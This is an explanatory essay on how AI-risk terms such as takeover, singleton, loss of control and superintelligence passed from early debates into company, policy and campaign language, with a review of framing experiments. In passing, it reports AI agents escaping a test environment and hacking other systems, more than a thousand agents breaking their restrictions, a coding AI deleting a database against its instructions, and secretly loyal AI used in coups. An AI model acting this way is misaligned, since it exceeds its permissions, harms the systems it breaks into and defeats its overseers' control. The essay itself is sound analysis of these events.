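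Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed many people to cooperate, but AI could do their work instead. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A thousand copies of one AI would probably nearly all make the same choice, so if one would go along, the plotters may have no one else to fear. The protection Claude's refusal offers therefore depends heavily on how Anthropic trains a single model, and Anthropic can train the next one differently.

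Anthropic asks Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether somebody gained it by a fair process, whether it remains subject to checks, and whether they are acting openly. The second test would count against the Sysop, the AI Nanny and CEV, because people could not have removed any of them simply by deciding to. Anthropic also asks Claude to protect other people's ability to say no, rather than relying mainly on the machine's good intentions as Yudkowsky did.

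"Constitution" is a loaded term too. A writer for Lawfare objects that it borrows the symbolic authority of public law for "what remains a corporate product" under Anthropic's ultimate authority. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, whose title recalls Sandberg's 2001 charge, argues that political constitutions work by deterring abuses of power. Its example is the Roman Republic, where consuls, senate and assemblies could block one another. Anthropic writes Claude's constitution, trains Claude on it and can amend it, so the document alone does not divide power in this way. Atkins's 2001 comparison of the Sysop to the US Constitution had the same problem, because citizens could not amend the Sysop.

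Anthropic's leaders have also distanced themselves from the race that the early lists imagined. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that his "Race to the Top" means adopting good practices that competitors will feel pressure to copy, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He wants "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process behind Yudkowsky's seed AI. Yet he opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He still cares who builds AI first, but the rivals he names are states, while the early lists named uploads and megalomaniacs.

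### "We would rather never build superintelligence"

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than do so in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future", and that every leading laboratory should make the same commitment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company that wanted to pass a limit would first have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

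This goes further than Altman's 2015 email, in which he argued that AI could not be stopped and gave this as a reason to build it first. But he and Brockman still call it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI. They argue that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. They also say that OpenAI made a real sacrifice in September by pausing training of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment. According to Constantin, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

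*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders as saying that even with "perfectly aligned AI, something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". In 2001 Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to be beyond anyone's control, and tried to make sure this would not matter. Den Otter had told him that it was never good to be completely at someone's mercy. OpenAI's leaders now side with den Otter, at least in principle.

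Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. A lower score means better prediction. Perplexity describes a single model, whereas a decisive strategic advantage is a relation between one party and everyone else. A shared limit would stop any company from getting ahead by building a better predictor than the rules allow, but a company could still run a million more copies than its rivals or connect them to more factories and weapons.

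### Kept, renamed and dropped

| Old word | What the companies did with it | Likely origin of today's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Kept: missing from OpenAI's Charter, central to its 2026 statements | The lists, through Bostrom's book |
| Takeover | Kept by Anthropic; OpenAI prefers "concentrate power" | Ordinary language, with some influence from the lists |
| Singleton | Dropped, though the fear of a single ruler remains | "One mind to rule the world" may owe something to Bostrom |
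| Decisive strategic advantage | Renamed a "decisive superintelligence lead" | Probably Bostrom's book |
| Friendly AI | Renamed "aligned", "safe" or "beneficial" AI | Researchers who had used the old term |
| Hard takeoff | Kept in OpenAI's early emails; later a "fast" takeoff | The lists, through blogs |
| Seed AI | Renamed "recursive self-improvement" | The lists and earlier writing on machine intelligence |
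| Sysop | Dropped | None |
| CEV | Dropped in favour of "democratic processes" | Ordinary political language |
| Benevolent dictator | "Dictatorship" in private, without "benevolent" | Probably independent of the lists |

The origins in the table are not equally certain. The evidence for "hard takeoff" is a forwarded blog post and a reply within the hour. There is no similar evidence for "dictatorship", and two people negotiating with a forceful investor could have thought of the word without an old email list. "Loss of control" is just as ordinary, and Amodei uses the phrase in its everyday sense when he writes about whether "we lose control of a model".

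An idea can also stay in use after people stop using the word for it. No company proposes a Sysop, but Anthropic wants Claude to refuse certain requests from anyone, including Anthropic, just as Yudkowsky's API would have rejected some requests no matter who sent them. The Sysop was supposed to control all access to the physical world, whereas someone Claude refuses can look for another AI or do the work without one.

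## Which of the old words do governments and campaigners use?

Governments have to describe the danger in words that lawyers can apply and that officials from rival countries will agree to. In their documents, "loss of control" has mostly replaced "takeover". But "superintelligence", which was used on the early email lists, now appears in a petition, a bill before the US Congress and the name of a presidential task force.

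### From "takeover" to "loss of control"

Two definitions of loss of control have the most authority because large groups of experts and officials worked on both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web version of the text, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

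The European definition sets a much lower bar. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, gave the example of a coding AI that wiped a production database despite instructions to change nothing. They thought the code would cover such incidents because people could not reliably direct the AI, but the international report would not because people could easily regain control. They used the report's 2025 edition, which required "no clear path to regaining control" and left it unclear whether a very expensive recovery would count, as it does under the 2026 wording.

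The table applies both definitions to cases from the older debates and to newer ones. It also includes *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which covers people "passively ceding control" as well as AI systems that actively undermine it.

| Case | International report, 2026 | EU code | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents break their restrictions, and the company stops them two weeks later | No | Yes | No |
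| An AI permanently seizes power against everyone's wishes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People hand over one decision after another and cannot take them back | Fits the definition, but the report's chapter sets it aside | Only if they can no longer direct, modify or shut down the models | Yes |
| A dictator rules through an AI that obeys every order | No | No | No |
| A kindly Sysop protects everyone, and nobody can switch it off | Yes | Yes | Yes |

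None of these definitions of "loss of control" covers the dictator's AI, because somebody controls it. On the Extropians list, "takeover" could mean a person, an upload or an AI gaining power over everybody else, whereas "loss of control" includes the AI but not the person. The definitions do cover the Sysop, however good its values are, so officials have in effect sided with den Otter without having to argue about benevolent dictators.

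The EU code deals with powerful people separately and less firmly. Companies that sign it must assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. "Concentration of power" appears only in a longer list of examples that companies use when looking for further risks.

### An accident or a hijacking?

In other industries, "loss of control" often means an accident. Stix and colleagues found American and European authorities using it for a car that swerves off the driver's intended path, an aircraft that leaves its flight path and a missing radioactive source. When somebody seizes an aircraft by force, people call it a hijacking, and they try to prevent it with locked cockpit doors rather than the better instruments and training that help a pilot who loses control.

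Around 1951, Alan Turing wrote that people should expect machines "to take control" at some stage, and he referred to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes in a footnote that the machines in the novel never take control. The international report names Turing, I. J. Good and the mathematician Norbert Wiener as early sources of the concern, so officials could have learned of it without the email lists.

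The phrase "loss of control" seems to be a recent label for older fears. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, but most of the works never used the phrase. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues likewise observe that people who discuss the subject are usually thinking of a takeover by a capable AI with the wrong goals.

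The new label is less clear about who is to blame. A reader cannot tell from the short definitions alone whether an AI fought its way out, a company released it carelessly, or people gave up their power a little at a time. The first would call for stronger barriers, the second for liability and inspections, and the third for limits on what people may delegate. A politician who hears only that control might be "lost" has little reason to ask who would be responsible.

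The full documents are more specific. According to the international report, a disaster requires an AI that can undermine control, that tends to do so, and that people deploy where it can do harm. The report also considers that someone might order an AI to escape. The EU code puts "power-seeking" in quotation marks when it lists a model's possible tendencies, perhaps because the drafters were uneasy about the term, but uses it without the marks a page later.

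The blander phrase, "loss of control", is also more practical. Testers can check whether a model evades monitoring without agreeing on whether it wants power, and the international report defines the relevant abilities entirely by a system's observable behavior. In 2001 Yudkowsky asked for a "morally neutral term" for the Sysop. "Loss of control" is closer to neutral than most of the suggestions he got, though it still has negative connotations.

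Some writers again describe loss of control as something an AI does. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concentrates on "loss of control from power-seeking AI" and sets aside AI that is merely unpredictable. A bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, defines loss of control by listing things an AI might do, for example that it "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms".

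Chin and colleagues would instead define the term more broadly. They define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them, and argue that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. An AI that disrupted the food supply would reduce people's control even if it had no plan to rule anyone. They conclude that such losses have long been possible. They are right that a takeover is only one way for people to lose their say over the future, but an official deciding when to declare an emergency needs a narrower definition.

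### "Superintelligence" in politics

Researchers who wanted to sound respectable had often avoided the word "superintelligence", but companies made it ordinary. In 2025 Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Campaigners could now oppose something that companies openly said they were building.

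In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". It described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition.

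On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would make such a ban permanent. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Sanders describing superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". Their much broader official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any AI that can, or could easily be modified to, "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

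Sanders had described a mind both smarter than any human and beyond control. Under the bill's summary, an AI that merely equals people at a broad range of tasks is superintelligent, even if it does exactly what it is told. The summary does not specify whether "human" means an average person or the best expert. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI for What Tomorrow's AI Might Do* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day of the announcement, and Axios reports that Greg Brockman thought it might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If it is, it would probably also meet the bill's definition of superintelligence.

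The ban didn't need such a low threshold. A ban that applied only to an AI already able to overthrow governments might come too late, but the bill has a separate provision for less capable systems, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The definition matters because individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies the "corporate death penalty". People who heard only the bill's name would probably expect it to ban something more exotic.

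The clause about disempowerment also restores some of the meaning that "loss of control" leaves out. Whether it applies depends on what an AI can do, no matter who gives the orders, so it would cover an obedient AI that a general could use to overthrow the government.

The encyclopaedia entry *Superintelligence ban* traces the idea of a ban to the early debates and mentions Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It describes their warnings accurately but is misleading about the remedy, because Yudkowsky dismissed a ban as impossible in 2001. His forecast of superintelligence had not changed by 2023, but he was now calling in *Time* for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He repeated the demand in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares.

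According to the Washington Examiner, President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Because an intelligence chief leads it, the name can also refer to spying. The name also recalls the Space Force, which Trump created in his first term, and makes super intelligence sound like something a country would want on its side. Three weeks earlier, Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

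The following month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. It warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to Good, could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

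Zuckerberg was offering superintelligence to customers, Sanders wanted to imprison people for building it, and Trump named a government body after it. We can therefore infer very little about what speakers want done from their use of the word. The *Qiushi* essay and Sanders are closer to each other on policy than either is to Trump, since both treat an AI that escapes human control as a danger that countries should face together.

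### A race between countries

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. According to Reuters, Trump said in November 2026 that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

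This resembles den Otter's plan to "finish the dash for SI in first place", but politicians need not have got the idea from the Extropians, since the United States had already raced Germany to the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union to the Moon. Some advocates did know the older ideas about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted a government AGI project in his essays *Situational Awareness* (2024), quoted Good on the intelligence explosion.

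Politicians also use "race" to mean both competition to sell chips and software and competition for a decisive strategic advantage. Sales competition can have several winners, and the runner-up may still make a profit, but only one competitor can gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the loser might have no second chance. A speech can switch between these meanings and make losing an export market sound like losing a war.

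Even in the second kind of race, going faster is not always sensible. Suppose two countries each have a 50 per cent chance of finishing first if both are careful, with a 10 per cent risk of a disaster that ruins everyone. If one of them rushes, its chance of finishing first rises to 70 per cent, but the risk of disaster rises to 30 per cent. If that country values its own victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's victory at *v*, being careful is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) and rushing is worth 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*). Rushing is better only if *v* is less than one-sixth, so a country that thinks its rival's victory would be half as good as its own should be careful.

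Den Otter put *v* close to zero. Yudkowsky put it close to 1 when he told him that "your success counts as my success". The word "race" encourages people to assume den Otter's value, because the runner who comes second in a race loses. Someone might have good reasons for a low *v* when the rival is an authoritarian state, but they should give those reasons separately.

Hanson warned in 2008 that others might treat a plan to reach superintelligence first as an act of war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang made a similar argument about defence policy. They argued that a state bidding for an AI monopoly should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and they opposed an AGI Manhattan Project partly for this reason. They called the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".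 Den Otter hoped that similar deterrence would keep a thousand uploads at peace, but states have spies and cyberweapons to carry it out.

### Who would be in charge?

In 2003, Hibbard worried that rich organisations would use obedient AI to get their way. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine an extreme version of this, arguing that leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could replace them with workers that never refuse. An AI's builders might also give it a secret loyalty. The danger here comes from whoever the AI works for, even when it works perfectly. The word "coup" raises the question of consent, as "takeover" used to, and points to constitutional remedies, such as making sure that no single official can command the government's AI.

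Sanders combines this fear with the fear of rogue machines. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the senator's office attacks "AI oligarchs", and Sanders says that companies are "losing control" of their technology. If the companies lose control, the oligarchs will not be in power. The two dangers could still arrive one after the other, or from different systems, and a ban would address both. Rules for keeping AI obedient would help only with rogue machines, and could make the danger from oligarchs worse.

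A ban or a strict international agreement also raises the question of power, because somebody has to enforce it. In the summer of 2026, readers of Astral Codex Ten, the successor to the blog Slate Star Codex, debated "Plan A", a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to slow AI down together. One commenter asked who would set the permitted speed from day to day, and what would stop them from abusing the job. Another compared concentrating political power to solve the AI problem with "unclogging the kitchen sink by burning your house down". A third imagined immigration officers, with a bigger budget, raiding suspected data centres. A supporter of the plan answered that the officers could shut a data centre down and send everyone home, which would harm people less than deporting them.

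The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that defending against a superintelligence requires central control of AI, while defending against people who misuse AI requires spreading power out. They consider this conflict inescapable. Bostrom saw much the same conflict in 2005, when he argued that a singleton could prevent an arms race but that a bad one might never fall. Plan A would not create a singleton by his definition, because the countries would keep their own taxes, territories and armies. That could change if AI became the source of nearly all military and economic power, because an authority that nobody could defy about AI would then be hard to defy about anything else.

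One reader in this debate took a position similar to den Otter's. This reader thought cooperation with China was impossible and proposed a nuclear first strike on its cities while the United States still had the advantage.

### "Security" and "doomer"

In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, but the government also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

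Britain dropped the word "safety" from its institute's name but kept most of the plan. According to figures in the international report, the renamed institute tested in 2025 whether AI models could do things they would need to copy themselves without help, such as obtaining computing power. Worried people on SL4 had wanted this kind of research. Researchers who studied bias lost more from the change, because "safety" was broad enough to include their subject and "security" was not. In the United States, the name changed after a new administration took office. That administration wanted less regulation, and presumably would have wanted it whatever the institute was called.

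Opponents of regulation also used "doomer" as an insult for people who feared AI. In August 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said that doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off" in which the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but that the best models were performing at similar levels.

That is a fair description of one side in the 2008 debate, and Hanson had also expected developers to stay close together. But a small gap between companies shows only that none of them is far ahead, not that any of them can control what it builds. The word "doomer" obscures this distinction by treating several forecasts as a single mood. It also exaggerates what many worried people believe. Someone who wants tests because they put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent still thinks catastrophe will probably be avoided.

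### Left and right

The 2025 Statement brought together people who rarely sign anything together, including Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; and the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The wording probably helped, because the preamble mentioned lost jobs, lost freedom and dignity, national security and human extinction, so each signer could have a different reason. The signers also didn't have to agree on who would enforce the prohibition.

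Campaigners have since tried a broader label, "pro-human". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) shows Sanders speaking at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington eight days before unveiling the bill. The label is at least as loaded as "Friendly", since it suggests that opponents are against humanity. Larry Page had called Musk a "specieist" for a similar preference for humans, which campaigners now use to praise themselves.

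Politicians on the left and right can unite around their interests without sharing a vocabulary or holding any view of superintelligence. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed block on state AI laws from a budget bill. Some senators wanted to protect children or musicians, and others wanted to protect the powers of their states.

Events probably mattered more than words for Sanders. In March 2026 the senator drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would have halted the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. By September he was targeting superintelligence itself. The announcement said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had since admitted that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems, and that more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI had worked together to break their restrictions. OpenAI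 took nearly two weeks to notice. These events were alarming even though none of them was a loss of control by the international report's definition, since people could still stop the AI.

The bill's sponsors used harsh language, calling the people who run companies like OpenAI "oligarchs", but some people in the industry still supported it. Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress but reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported it. One was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

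## Do labels change what people think about AI risk?

Researchers can test the effect of labels by giving randomly chosen groups of new readers the same text with different wording. They can't rerun the old debates with a kinder name for the Sysop, the superintelligence that would police the physical world.

These experiments give some idea of how much a label can change what people think, though most of them tested members of the public, and many varied words that nobody on the Extropians list argued about.

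### Ten names for one machine

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, collected ten terms that researchers had used for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. Each of 397 people, mostly in Britain, saw one term and rated whatever it brought to mind. The term explained 44 per cent of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed, 18 per cent in how competent and 14 per cent in how controllable. People thought a "computer program" was easier to control than "artificial intelligence".

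These effects are large, but participants had only the term to judge by, and the terms don't all mean the same thing. For example, a computer really is more familiar than a "sophisticated statistical model". When the same people judged whether the machine would do better than a human at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, the term made no detectable difference.

In a second experiment, 622 people read about a machine that either assigned a worker a maintenance job or evaluated his phone calls with customers. They rated an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" as fairer than "artificial intelligence", and trusted it more. But the effect of a term can depend on the task. The statistical model got the best ratings of any machine for evaluating calls and the worst for assigning work. A longer questionnaire about fair procedures showed no effect of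 the term.

Labels had less effect on a question about policy. In an older survey, *General attitudes toward AI*, the AI governance research group GovAI asked Americans whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. About 82 per cent agreed, with no statistically significant differences between the three versions. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* gives a sample of 2,000. With about 667 people per version, a survey can reliably detect only differences of about six percentage points or more. Agreement was also already so high that a more frightening word had little room to raise it.

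### A mind or a mechanism

In 2001 Yudkowsky blamed some of the hostility to the Sysop on how people react to the idea of a mind in charge. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a related idea on 815 people in the United States. They rewrote articles about language models and recommendation systems in two versions. One version says that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other refers instead to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether people might lose control of AI and who was responsible when it caused harm.

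Hou and colleagues reported the results as Bayes factors, which show how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the data favoured the hypothesis that the human-like wording made no difference, and the result for the remaining outcome was inconclusive.

Of the 815 participants, 97 instead read articles about the dangers of AI, including one that compared AI to nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favourably, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. They also had less confidence in safety testing, though the questions about it differed before and after the reading, which might explain part of the drop. An article's content therefore mattered more than whether it described AI as a person.

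The experiment is weakest on loss of control, the question closest to the old debates. For language models alone, the effects of human-like wording and the alarming articles on beliefs about loss of control were inconclusive. Hou and colleagues tested only one reading session and caution that small effects could build up over time.

Researchers found signs that people who had read the alarming articles described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards. If that holds up, fear may sometimes cause personifying language rather than result from it. People who wrote "despot" on a mailing list were not necessarily frightened by the word.

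A definition may change what people think more than a turn of phrase does. In a pilot survey for the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people each read one of five definitions of AI. The two most effective definitions both called AI a computer process for finding patterns in data, and one added that AI lacked human awareness. After reading either one, people talked less about AI as sentient. But everyone in the pilot read a definition, so part of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice.

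*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment, showed some participants pictures of menacing AIs from films. The pictures had no effect, but a sentence about AI's dangers had a small effect. Support for developing AI was 55 per cent among people who read that sentence, 59 per cent among those who read a hopeful one and 58 per cent among those who read neither.

### Testing the movement's own names

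Rethink Priorities, a research group within effective altruism, has tested some of the names its own movement uses. It therefore has an interest in finding popular ones, although it published unflattering results. In *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, about 1,400 American adults rated causes under either a moderate or a more controversial description. For AI work, the moderate description was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while the controversial one was about threats that could cause human extinction.

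People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, but how much less varied widely between causes. The controversial description of pandemic work also mentioned the destruction of humanity, and people liked it as much as the moderate one, so mentioning the end of humanity does not always put people off. The two AI descriptions also differed in that only the moderate one mentioned research and regulation.

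A second study showed about 2,100 Americans either a name, a description without the name, or both. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well as a bare name, "existential security" did poorly, and "longtermism", the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority, did worst. Adding a description made people more positive about nearly everything except longtermism. Many people apparently gave neutral ratings to the bare names because they did not know what the names meant.

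This is relevant to the old worry about "Friendly AI", a term with a long technical definition that few newcomers had read. An explanation can make up for an obscure name, but not if people dislike the idea itself. In a third study, about 1,200 British adults saw names and descriptions together, so they were rating the causes as well as the names. They gave AI safety an average of 6.00 out of 7 and longtermism 4.75.

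Polls that use different terms without assigning them at random are harder to interpret. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the median American expected "artificial general intelligence" within two years but "human-level" AI within five, although many writers use the two terms to mean much the same thing. In the same survey, 48 per cent were concerned that AI was "likely to cause human extinction" and 52 per cent were concerned about "the possibility" that it would end the human race. The second statement is weaker, so the gap may not be due to the word "extinction".

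People who reject a warning about AI may do so for reasons other than its wording. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 per cent of people agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. The most common objection, raised by 36 per cent of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more.

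### Do stories about extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as many AI ethics researchers argue. Its three experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not tone.

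The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. The June 2024 experiment, with 4,800 Americans, repeated questions from the two earlier ones.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
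| How serious present harms would be (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| How likely present harms are (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only the first estimate, −0.42, supports the distraction argument, and the larger, later experiment did not reproduce it. The later result's 95 per cent range, calculated from the published figures, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a slight distraction effect but not one as large as the first estimate.

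People in all the groups considered present harms more likely than existential ones. This is fairly good evidence that a few headlines do not make readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But people could rate both dangers highly, whereas money and front-page space are limited. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. These effects were a large part of the ethics researchers' complaint.

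### What campaigners have tested

Campaigners usually want to know which message works best, so the messages they test differ in subject as well as wording. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages in each. Of the six themes, jobs did best, children came second and existential risk came last.

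Two of the paper's authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and they were looking for a message to use. Their method only ranked messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked one might still persuade people. It measured which messages people found compelling, not whether anyone later signed a petition.

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservatives and liberals to find a persuasive case for regulating AI. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), first-round warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and catastrophe then seemed plausible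 to both groups.

The firm had no control group and also changed the script to admit that the danger sounded like science fiction, so it can't say how much of the effect came from the story alone. Still, a real event apparently worked where famous names had not. Conservatives grudgingly accepted specific rules, such as a "kill switch", but distrusted "more regulation" as a concept, which was the most informative result about wording. In the first round, people had supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

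Polls that use strong words can also make opinion look firmer than it is. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. In Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of the whole sample put AI among their two most important issues. About 93 per cent of those who thought extinction likely, a quarter of the whole sample, did not rank AI that high. A word might therefore change what people believe about AI without changing their priorities.

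### From survey panels to a mailing list

Den Otter and Yudkowsky argued for years, asked each other for definitions and knew what the other meant by most of his words. People like them should be harder to sway with a label than survey participants, who may spend a few minutes on a subject they have hardly considered, though none of these experiments tested that.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 people before and after a Harvard University event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The results suggest that people's responses can depend heavily on what they already know. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20 per cent lowered their estimate and none raised it. Because the audience had chosen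 to attend and heard an evening of arguments, this is evidence about how firmly experts hold their views, not about the effect of labels.

Words could also matter more on a list than in a survey, because members see them every day and can leave. Suppose an off-putting name drives away an extra 2 per cent of subscribers each month. A survey the size of GovAI's would probably miss a two-point difference, but after two years the list would have lost about 38 per cent of its members (1 − 0.98^24). Those who remained might be comfortable with the name.

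### A test with the Sysop

A better experiment would give people who know the field, such as AI researchers, lawyers and political philosophers, the same description of the Sysop under different names. The name could be "Sysop", "Protector", "Transition Guide", "enlightened despot" or "System A". Participants would say whether they would accept the arrangement and answer factual questions about it, such as what it would forbid and whether anyone could switch it off. To test Yudkowsky's theory directly, half of each group could read that a mind enforces the rules and half that an unconscious mechanism does.

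| What changes with the name | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Answers to the factual questions | The name misleads people about the proposal |
| Approval, but not the factual answers | The name carries a judgement that readers adopt |
| Both at first, but neither after discussion | The name matters until people examine the proposal |
| Neither | People are reacting to the arrangement itself |

The researchers would need about 63 people per name, or 315 for all five, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two names. For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, they would need about 175 per name. Experts are scarce, so dropping a name or two might be wiser. The researchers would also have to ask who recognised the Sysop, since those readers' opinions about the old debate would affect their answers.

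A second stage could resemble a mailing list more closely than reading alone does by putting people into discussion groups of eight, with each group using one name for several weeks. The researchers would record who changed their mind, who stopped posting and whether the group could agree on a next step. Members of a group influence one another, so eight of them provide less information than eight separate people. If a fifth of the variation in opinion lay between groups, the study would need about 151 people per name instead of 63, or 19 groups.
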